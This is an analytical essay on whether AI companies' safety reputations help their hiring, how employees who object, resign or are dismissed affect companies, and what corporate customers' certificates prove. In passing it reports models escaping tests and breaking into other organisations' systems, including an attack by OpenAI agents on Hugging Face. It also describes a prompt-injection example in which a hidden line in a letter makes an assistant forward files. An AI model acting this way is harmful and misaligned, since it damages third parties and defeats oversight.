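
Safety frameworks spread more widely, but hiring is only one possible reason. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, and Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025. Britain asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs within days of that deadline, so it explains the timing better than anything job candidates told them. Dubach argues in *Two Anthropics*, a critical essay on Anthropic's strategy, that the similarity between its framework and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind does not prove that Anthropic caused it, because all three faced similar pressure from regulators.

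Companies could copy the form of these frameworks more easily than their strictest terms. All of the frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's first version committed it to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind, whereas Google DeepMind's first version allowed extra protocols instead of a halt. A candidate who checked only whether each company had a framework would have missed this difference.

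Embedded evaluators are a more recent test. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026 and later wrote that the company had begun working with some. OpenAI then announced that it was allowing "at least some form of" embedded evaluators, as thezvi put it in the weekly newsletter *AI #197*. The term can mean anything from a tester with an employee's access to one who sees only what the company selects. The change also came within a few months, after a very public challenge and alongside a White House accord that Amodei says advocated similar steps. Recruits' letters may have been one influence among several.

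Evidence from recruits themselves can also be unreliable. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may cite a factor X whether or not it mattered to them. Rivals then overestimate how much X matters in recruiting. He still thinks the effects are usually good. Amodei's request adds to the problem because it comes from the new employer's chief executive and already contains the answer.

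Some critics accept that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) attacks what it sees as the company's race to build the most capable AI it can control, but grants that Anthropic has "probably" improved some competitors' safety practices. The disagreement is over whether this benefit outweighs the harm. Amodei admits that his method works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi replies that rivals are then drawn into racing on capabilities as well as safety, and that a company can still set an example from second place.

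### What the hiring figures can show

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published the most widely quoted figures on where AI researchers and engineers go. It used public LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of employees were still at each company two years after joining. The share was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

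Other counts compare how many people a company hired with how many it lost. Mint reported one that SignalFire released in August 2025, and Fortune (2026) published figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks scientific and technical talent.

| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, August 2025) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per one lost (Zeki, 2025) |
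|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64%, whole company | 2.07 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17, all of Google | about 2, in the third quarter of 2026 |

Zeki and SignalFire both put Anthropic first, but Zeki's ratio for it is eight times SignalFire's. They counted different groups of people over different periods, so the size of Anthropic's lead is very uncertain. Its lead over Google DeepMind on retention is clearer but tiny, at two points. Google DeepMind's position has weakened a good deal since the second quarter of 2023, when its ratio in Zeki's data was about 12 to 1.

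The 80% also covers only employees who had completed two years by the time of the study. They had to have joined by early 2023, when Anthropic was a small company that former OpenAI staff had founded largely over disagreements about safety. The Indian Express, citing the prospectus, put Anthropic's workforce at about 940 at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in late September 2026, so most of today's employees joined too late for the study to cover them. SignalFire's next annual report (2026) gave no new retention or movement figures for the AI companies, but found that they were coming to resemble big technology companies, with sizeable sales, legal and recruiting departments.

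#### Company age and size

Fast growth produces a high ratio of hires to departures even if nobody is especially loyal. If a company of 1,000 people loses 10% of them in a year and doubles in size, it hires 1,100 people and loses 100, a ratio of 11. A company of 10,000 that also loses 10% but grows by only 10% hires 2,000 and loses 1,000, a ratio of 2. Small headcounts and short histories also make retention at Anthropic and OpenAI hard to assess, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025).

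Company size may also affect the 8 to 1 and 11 to 1 figures. If one company has three times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally willing to switch, three will leave the larger company for every one who leaves the smaller. SignalFire mentions no correction for this in its note on methods. It did say that some of the movement was to be expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and Google DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team, but it called the scale striking.

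#### Shares

Anthropic's employees own part of a company whose value rose almost sixfold in 15 months. Mint valued it at $170 billion in August 2025, while the Meta offers were still arriving. The Week's *Anthropic* put it at $1 trillion after the November 2026 listing, and reported that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees were millionaires. Shares worth $10 million at the start of that period could be worth nearly $59 million at the end, less any dilution from new shares.

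Refusing to leave turned out to be profitable for many people, but they could not have known that in 2025. Anyone who turned down a guaranteed fortune for shares of uncertain value must have believed in the company. They may have believed in its safety work or only in its prospects, and LinkedIn data does not distinguish between the two.

#### Better models

Engineers also like to work on the best products. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that the preference for Anthropic was probably cyclical, and that people would want to work for OpenAI again once it released GPT-5. OpenAI released it that same week. Zeki's figures for 2025 still put Anthropic well ahead, but they cover the whole year, including the seven months before the release, so they don't show whether he was right. Anthropic's models were also popular with programmers, the people it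 wanted to hire.

SignalFire's own explanation in May 2025 was about the autonomy Anthropic gives researchers, its flexible working, its lack of office politics and the popularity of its Claude models with developers, and did not mention safety. Three months later Heather Doshay, a partner at the firm, told Mint that Anthropic's mission was a huge draw. She said most AI companies invest heavily in guardrails, but Anthropic is unusually outspoken about it. If she is right, applicants are attracted partly by what Anthropic says about safety, and a rival that spent as much on safety but said less about it would attract fewer of them.

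The mission, the quality of the models and the value of the shares probably all attract researchers, and they reinforce one another. Researchers who come for the mission help build better models, which raise the value of the shares. TechRepublic reported that when pay is similar, younger researchers often choose an employer for its mission and values, which is roughly what the theory of compensating differentials predicts. Measuring how much a safety reputation contributes would require comparing offers made to the same AI researcher, as Stern did for biologists.

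### The people a reputation attracts

A company that recruits by claiming to prioritize safety will hire people who care whether the claim is true. As employees, they can see what customers and legislators can't, such as how much computing power the safety team gets and what happens when it objects to a launch. This raises p, the chance of exposure in the simple model. It also adds to L, because disappointed employees may work less hard, as in the Besley and Ghatak example, or leave, and some resign publicly. A company known for safety therefore risks more by making an empty claim than one that recruits mainly with money.

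Staff and applicants can also debate a company's public record. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety advocacy group, listed nine actions from the previous year that he thought undermined Anthropic's commitments. He concluded that the company's main aim was to win the race to superintelligence. Amodei replied that he disagreed with some of the items and that a list of the company's costly pro-safety actions from the same year would far outweigh them. Employees who worked on any of those decisions can judge them better than people who only read the exchange.

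Growth weakens this check, although not in every respect. Suppose that 80% of Anthropic's 940 employees in 2024 had joined mainly for its mission, along with 30% of the 4,360 it has added since. These shares are invented, and the calculation ignores departures. The mission-minded group would have grown from about 750 people to about 2,060 but fallen from 80% of the staff to 39%. More people might speak up about a broken promise, but they would have a smaller share of colleagues to support them. Many newer employees work in sales, finance or recruiting, where they see little of how the company trains and tests its models.

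In August 2026 Axios, citing one person familiar with internal discussions, reported that Amodei was concerned that some recruits were coming for the money and not the mission. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles*, which relayed the story, noted that Anthropic had not publicly commented. This is thin evidence of what he said in private, but the concern is reasonable for any company whose shares are rising that fast. A few months later he told Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, that Anthropic was very disciplined about turning down technically talented people who aren't "oriented towards the public benefit". If it does this consistently, it is giving up able people in a scarce market for the sake of its culture.

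It is hard to tell which applicants care about safety. People Matters' *Anthropic’s junior tech hires drop from 27% to 9%* describes a company study in which Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly judge applicants on "judgment and commitment" because AI tools now do more of the technical work. Judgment is hard to assess in an interview, and commitment is harder because any applicant can claim it. As the company's shares rise in value, applicants with no interest in safety gain more by learning to sound committed to it.

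## Employees who object, resign or are dismissed

Employees who conclude that their company's safety claims are empty can leave, object from inside or keep quiet. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining in the hope of change "voice" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave, so voice is usually stronger when exit is possible.

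Hirschman noticed that when an organisation's product affects everyone, people who leave are still exposed to it. A researcher who quits an AI company for fear of a catastrophe, for example, would still suffer if it happened. Hirschman argued that people in this position have a reason to stay longer and keep objecting and, if they do go, to leave in protest and fight the organisation from outside. Several AI researchers have left in this way.

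Staff who leave over a broken promise add to L in the simple model because they are expensive to replace. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from autumn 2026, good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and nearly irreplaceable. A single resignation still costs far less than delaying a product. If a month's delay cost a company $500 million and each lost researcher cost $20 million, the company would save money by delaying only if it expected to lose more than 25 researchers otherwise.

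After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, about 95% of staff signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors reinstated him and stepped down. He was back within days. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* points out that Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and two other safety-minded colleagues apparently didn't sign. Many signatories were also about to sell shares in a deal that Altman's removal had put in doubt. The strongest threat AI staff have made so far helped a chief executive against a board that included some of the company's main advocates of safety.

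### Shares and silence at OpenAI in 2024

Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led the safety team, which the company had promised a fifth of its computing power. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had left within a few months, including two whom OpenAI had dismissed. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Outsiders had known about the promise for ten months but could not see whether OpenAI was keeping it. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

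Other former employees said nothing, and it soon emerged that their exit agreements were the reason. According to Lider's *Glavni ljudi napuštaju Altmanov Open AI zbog zabrinutosti za sigurnost*, a Croatian report from that month, these agreements barred people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then spoke out, could lose vested shares, which already belonged to them outright and were probably worth millions of dollars. Technology companies often use confidentiality agreements, but they rarely threaten vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

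Altman admitted that the clause existed and said the company was changing it. Later in May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. Publicity clearly caused the change, since the company acted within days of it and Altman addressed the complaint directly. The complaint was easy to prove from the contracts, and fixing it required little of the company.

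Leike's complaint about computing power would have been expensive to fix, and it had no comparable result. OpenAI closed his team and said it was integrating the group's work across its research. At the end of May, the board set up a safety and security committee, with Altman as one of its first members. The timing suggests the board was responding to the criticism, but a company can add a committee without changing its practice.

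The new terms left ordinary confidentiality rules in place. In June 2024, five former OpenAI researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop using broad confidentiality agreements to silence whistleblowers. Several current employees signed anonymously for fear of reprisals, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on safety. Leaking anonymously may protect employees less than they expect. Astral Codex Ten warns that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone deciding whether to leak it tends to reread it.

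#### Who stays behind

Hirschman thought the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, although they would also have complained most effectively. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 researchers would object to a rushed launch. Ten of them resign, and the company hires ten replacements, only two of whom would object. The number of likely objectors has fallen from 20 to 12, so the next objection is easier to ignore. This can happen without anyone planning it, even at a company that takes care not to punish dissent.

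Kokotajlo gave Fortune a similar account in 2024, saying that people focused on the safety of advanced AI were "being increasingly marginalized" at OpenAI. John Schulman, a co-founder who led its work on alignment (making models act as people intend), left that August for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November. But Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* also describes moves that were not protests, such as that of Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, one head of the team that assessed catastrophic risks, who gave up the post to work on healthcare at the same company. OpenAI said that a committee with a rotating chair now oversaw the risk work. Turnover in safety leadership is therefore a poor measure of how many people objected.

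### The 2026 letter and Jacob Coxon

In July 2026, 1,386 people, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to slow AI development. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed, guessed that signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at the companies building the most advanced models (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Signing in a large group is safer than objecting alone, and because the petition was addressed to the government, signatories didn't have to accuse their own employer. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the petition.

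OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, attributes this partly to growing concern among employees. The pauses came while both companies were investigating incidents in which their models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents were reason enough to pause, so the petition's effect is unclear.

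Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic around 8 September (reports differ by a day). He had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to win the race because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest.

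Coxon's warning was more believable because he gave up his shares and so could not profit from a higher share price. The prospect of losing unvested shares also discourages other employees from leaving. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. His resignation is therefore evidence of what insiders expect rather than of a broken promise.

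Two employees who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said senior staff were the most worried. By letting staff say this in public, Anthropic gives outsiders better information than most employers do, although neither man accused it of hiding anything.

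On 12 September, Dario Amodei published his call to slow down and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Altman promised to match it. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public attention surged after Coxon's post and how the chief executives then increased it. The resignation probably affected the timing, but it is less likely to have produced the whole policy in four days. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had also just published its findings on the attack by OpenAI's agents on the software company Hugging Face, a report Coxon called a shock. In October, Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access", excluding some categories of information, such as the designs of its models.

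### David Robinson

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the public safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he said the company's culture began from optimism that it could solve problems as they arose. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues there had ever had experience keeping aeroplanes or nuclear reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to hire people with that experience and to do new science on alignment before building much more capable models.

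OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators, catching bad behaviour earlier in training and holding models back when necessary, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism correct in a post that thezvi quotes. Nobody has documented a change that followed from the resignation. OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators in September, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* described its new monitoring system before his essay appeared.

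### The dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Wang. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak and suspected that it had passed through Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. It asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages on the app Signal to disappear. A week later, it dismissed them in simultaneous meetings.

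The accounts of why conflict:

| | What the researcher says OpenAI told them | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way, through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets and had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

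OpenAI said publicly that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that Wang's access to the email was not itself the problem. OpenAI has not said what the larger breach was. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

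All three had campaigned to keep models' written reasoning visible to humans, and Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They believe they lost their jobs because of this work, though Balesni has also said that part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation by exhausted people, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI was most likely angry about the leak and dismissed people near it. That explanation fits the shifting reasons for the dismissals without assuming a plot against safety work, but the dismissals would still be unfair if the researchers leaked nothing.

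In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He says he was dismissed for warning managers about foreign spies, but OpenAI denied that this was the reason. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT (relayed in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". These cases suggest retaliation, but journalists are much more likely to report the dismissal of a known critic than of someone else accused of breaking the same rule.

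A dismissal affects other staff in the same way whatever its true motive. Employees who don't know what their dismissed colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conduct is safe, so they avoid everything that resembles what those colleagues did. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise concerns. Shortly before his dismissal, he had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

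The three wrote to the board asking OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning visible and let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI said it agreed. thezvi points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it, so the agreement doesn't show that it did. Later in October, OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research, whom the three had feared it would cut off. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对*, OpenAI had blacked out nearly half of the evaluators' final report. The promise predated the letter, and California's attorney general had been investigating the company since September, so there is no good reason to credit the letter for the pilot.

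### How much companies fear departures

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that public criticism of AI companies works remarkably well for the effort it takes, partly because companies fear their staff will decide they are the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. OpenAI's retreat over vested shares supports his argument, as does Google's decision in 2018 not to renew Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, after thousands of employees signed a petition and about a dozen resigned.

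Departures have not visibly slowed hiring. OpenAI had about 770 employees when Altman returned in 2023 and several thousand two years later. Anthropic had 5,300 by the month Coxon left. In 2024 Google dismissed staff who had protested against its cloud contract with Israel. This April it announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, two months after a demonstration outside its London AI offices. Sofia Liguori, who had helped organise the demonstration, resigned from Google DeepMind in October. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that she told an interviewer staff should have gone on strike.

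Total headcount is a poor measure of the loss of particular people, because a company can hire a thousand salespeople in the year it loses its best alignment researchers. No one knows how fast these companies would have grown without the resignations, either. Still, companies have conceded most clearly to staff when they gave up little by doing so, and OpenAI dismissed three well-known safety researchers in one afternoon at the height of public concern. Managers seem to fear departures enough to rewrite a contract, but there is little evidence that this fear alone has made them delay a product.

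Astral Codex Ten proposes that staff organise, in a formal union or something looser, so that a company would face losing many researchers at once. It argues that companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them, and that organised staff could change this by threatening to expose broken promises. Executives who intend to keep their word might welcome such a group. In the simple model, it would raise both p and L if its members cared more about the promise than about the value of their shares.

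## What corporate customers ask for and what certificates prove

Corporate customers see less of an AI company than its staff do, but they can refuse to sign a contract until the company answers their questions. The evidence they collect, such as certificates, audit reports and test results, is called assurance. A European health insurer that wants an AI assistant to read and answer its customers' letters would normally ask the supplier for most of the documents below, and then try the product itself.

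| Evidence | What it examines | Who pays | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | How the supplier says it protects data | Each side, in staff time | Whether the answers are true |
| SOC 2 report | Whether the supplier's controls over data exist and work | The supplier | What the model says and does |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the supplier runs a system for managing its AI | The supplier | Whether any particular model is safe |
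| Data-retention and indemnity terms | Nothing, because they are promises | The supplier, if it has to compensate the customer | Whether it keeps its word on data |
| EU AI Act documents | A model's abilities, limits and intended uses, as its developer describes them | The developer | Usually, whether an outsider would agree |
| Trial | The model's work on the customer's own tasks | Mostly the customer | Rare failures, and misuse by other people |

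### From questionnaire to contract

Dupple's *Enterprise AI Buying Trends 2026*, a marketing guide for sellers, estimates that a contract worth $100,000 to $1 million a year takes 5 to 12 months to close, and advises suppliers to have their security documents ready before they pursue one. The insurer's security team usually starts with a questionnaire, which can have hundreds of questions about encryption, staff access to data and how soon the supplier would report a break-in. Nobody inspects anything at this stage, but a false written answer can lose the supplier the contract or lead to a lawsuit, so the answers are a little more believable than a press release.

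A SOC 2 report backs up some of those answers. An independent accounting firm examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier chooses which of its systems to include and whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report describes the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The accountant might check how quickly a sample of people who left the company lost access to customer data. A Type 2 report lists the failures the accountant found, so the insurer learns much more by reading it than by confirming that the supplier has one.

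ISO/IEC 42001 is newer, and is the only one of the certificates written for AI. ISO, the international standards organisation, intends it for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews a company uses to run its AI work. According to CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?*, the standard has 38 controls under nine objectives, and each company selects the controls that apply to it. DQS, a certification company, describes an independent two-stage audit followed by periodic checks.

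The auditor might confirm that the supplier has a procedure for assessing how a new system could affect people, and that staff follow it, but this doesn't show that the system treats people well. Modulos, which sells compliance software, says a certified company "can still ship a weak model". CyberSaint, which also sells compliance tools, says the standard does not cover the safety of individual models. Both firms would gain if buyers thought the certificate proved more, which makes the admission credible. A company can also certify only part of its business. Aguardic, a third vendor, claims that buyers never check whether the audit covered the product they are buying. It offers no figures, but the claim is plausible because checking requires reading the scope statement, which is harder to find than the logo.

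The insurer will then want a contract that requires the supplier to delete its customers' letters after a fixed time and not to train models on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promise business customers that they won't train on their data by default, according to AI Time Journal's *How to Choose an LLM Vendor in 2026*, but the terms differ between business and consumer products with the same brand name. If an employee pastes a letter into a personal account, the contract may not cover it. Employees use AI tools on their own often enough for this to matter. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025*, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures' annual report on corporate AI, estimate that 27% of company spending on AI applications starts with individual users, compared with 7% for ordinary software. In those cases, the company may not send its questionnaire until staff already depend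 on the tool.

The large developers offer business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover their costs if someone sues them over copyright in what the models write. In principle this is closer to a costly signal than the rest of the paperwork, because a supplier that was careless about copyright should expect to pay out more often. But it covers a narrow risk. If an insurer's assistant gives a policyholder wrong medical information, the insurer usually has to rely on the contract's general liability clause, which often caps compensation at about a year's fees.

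The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them a description of what the model can do, where it fails and what it is for. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks to the public, but they answer to the EU's AI Office for that, so the insurer may never see the results. If the insurer used the assistant to set the price of people's health cover, the Act would treat the assistant as high-risk, and the supplier would have to provide instructions for use and declare that the system meets the Act's requirements. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and for most high-risk uses the Act lets suppliers check their own compliance. BSI, a company that issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, states that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation, so a certificate is no substitute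 for meeting the Act's requirements.

Only the trial tests the model on the insurer's own letters. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology chiefs use public benchmarks to narrow their list of models and then run their own tests. A trial on 5,000 letters will show how often the assistant misreads an ordinary complaint. But if the assistant reveals a stranger's medical records once in every 100,000 letters, the trial has about a 5% chance of catching it.

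### Whose safety the customer pays for

Nearly everything in this process concerns harm to the insurer. It loses money if the assistant leaks records, invents a policy term or gets the company sued. It also loses money if a prompt injection attack succeeds, for example when a line hidden in a letter gets the assistant to forward other people's files. The insurer has good reason to pay more for a model that resists such attacks, but almost none to pay more for one that refuses to help a stranger design a virus, because the insurer would suffer no more from the virus than anyone else.

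Some safety work protects both the public and corporate customers. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article on the company's corporate sales, describes how Anthropic uses separate AI models to screen what users type for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. A screen that stops a would-be poisoner may also stop a policyholder from tricking an insurer's AI assistant. Anthropic also keeps scientific papers on potentially dangerous viruses out of its training data, which doesn't help the insurer and could make the model slightly less useful to a drug company.

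A developer that holds a model back for more testing can even hurt customers who want to upgrade quickly. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed about 150 technical leaders at large companies and start-ups in summer 2025 and found that 45% of Anthropic's users were using Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of Claude 4's release. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, so a short delay might lose the developer few customers, but a long one would give rivals time to win them over. In Tsoy's model, a developer recovers part of the value of safety through fees, but those fees reward it only for preventing errors that hurt its own customers.

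### Whether a safety reputation wins contracts

Anthropic is the natural test case because it is known for safety and sells mainly to businesses. Kahn reports that its safety reputation helps it sell to them. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told him that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they felt its model was more secure than others. Salesforce isn't neutral, since it has invested in Anthropic, but Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support the customers' impression.

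Even so, Kahn attributes Anthropic's success with businesses largely to better performance on the work they care about, above all coding. The design company Figma chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps and kept OpenAI and Google models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had used only OpenAI's models in its office software until it found that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask. She was describing reliability, which a company could sell without reducing any risk to the public.

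VentureBeat, a technology news site, argues that Anthropic leads the corporate market because Claude is more predictable than its rivals, not because it is smarter. The article's strongest support comes from Gunjan Patel, an engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said that Anthropic had given safety and security a much higher priority than other developers. A security company might well choose a supplier for that reason. But the article takes its market figures from Tully and colleagues, who attribute Anthropic's lead to coding.

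Surveys of buyers cover more companies, but investors in the competing developers paid for most of them. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published the two reports above and *2024* (2024), an earlier edition of the annual one. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm which ran the interviews with technology chiefs, has invested in OpenAI and also published *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). The polling company Morning Consult ran the largest survey, *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026).

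| Survey | Investor in | Sample | What it found about buyers' reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, autumn 2024 | Anthropic | 600 US IT decision-makers | Reasons for changing model: security and safety 46%, price 44%, performance 42%, new capabilities 41% |
| Wang and colleagues, May 2025 | OpenAI | 100 chief information officers | Security and cost gaining ground on accuracy |
| Menlo Ventures, summer 2025 | Anthropic | About 150 technical leaders | Performance matters more than price |
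| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Anthropic | 495 US decision-makers | Coding drove Anthropic's lead |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | OpenAI | 100 senior executives at very large companies | Anthropic's newest models, and coding, drove its gains |
| Morning Consult, July 2026 | Not stated | 3,003 US managers | "Very important" at the largest companies: accuracy 78%, security 75%, compliance 73%, cost 52% |

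The 2024 figure makes safety look most important to buyers, but it is the least informative. Its "security and safety" answer combines worries about leaked records with worries about a catastrophe. The four reasons are also within five percentage points of each other, and even a random sample of 600 has a margin of error of about four points. Small changes in the question can also change the answers greatly. In the same survey, 44% of buyers gave price as a reason for changing model, but only 1% mentioned it when asked how they choose AI applications.

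Morning Consult asked about "security, privacy and data handling", which concerns harm to the buyer. Among the largest companies that had changed their AI arrangements in the past year, 48% gave this as a major reason, compared with 49% for quality and 22% for cost. This is the best evidence here that buyers act on security, but it relies on managers' own accounts, and few would tell a pollster that they don't much care about data handling.

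The two investors disagree about which AI company leads the corporate market, and each puts a company it has invested in first. Tully and colleagues at Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of corporate spending on language models and OpenAI 27%. Two months later, Andreessen Horowitz's survey put OpenAI's share at about 56%. The samples explain some of the gap, since Andreessen Horowitz surveyed only very large companies and left out AI coding start-ups, which use Claude heavily. It also acknowledges that its sample wasn't random, and OpenAI disputes Menlo's figures. Yet both investors attribute Anthropic's growth to its newest models and to coding. Their agreement on this is stronger evidence than either estimate of market share, because an OpenAI shareholder has no reason to exaggerate Claude's strengths.

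Anthropic's customer base also favours the coding explanation. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz found that Anthropic's adoption was highest among software companies and start-ups. If a reputation for safety were the main cause, it should be highest among cautious buyers such as banks and hospitals. Large companies were drawn to Google, partly by existing relationships and a trusted brand. In 2026, 65% of the large companies Andreessen Horowitz surveyed preferred established suppliers where they had the choice, citing trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing. Trust helps Microsoft at least as much as Anthropic. In Morning Consult's survey, 73% of the largest companies had approved or used Microsoft Copilot and 20% had approved or used Claude, although some Copilot users are using Claude without knowing it. The main evidence for the safety explanation is Salesforce's finance and health customers.

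Price explains little of Anthropic's growth so far, since Kahn found that rival models were considerably cheaper. Price could matter more if the models become equally good. One executive told Andreessen Horowitz in 2025 that the models were already good enough for most tasks and that price now mattered more. Distribution has also helped Anthropic grow. Amazon, which has committed $8 billion to the company, sells Claude through the world's largest cloud business.

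Together, the surveys suggest that a supplier needs adequate security to be considered at all and that performance then decides most contracts. A strong security record does little to help a supplier win a sale once its competitors have the same paperwork.

### What went wrong with website seals

A certificate can be worse than useless if careless companies are more eager to get it than careful ones. Economists call this adverse selection, and the usual example is health insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to fall ill.

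Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested for adverse selection among websites. Many sites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an organisation that certified their privacy practices. For about half a million of the most visited sites, Edelman compared the seals with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites with software. The software entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded programs from the sites, installed them on test computers and looked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

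| | TRUSTe seal | No TRUSTe seal |
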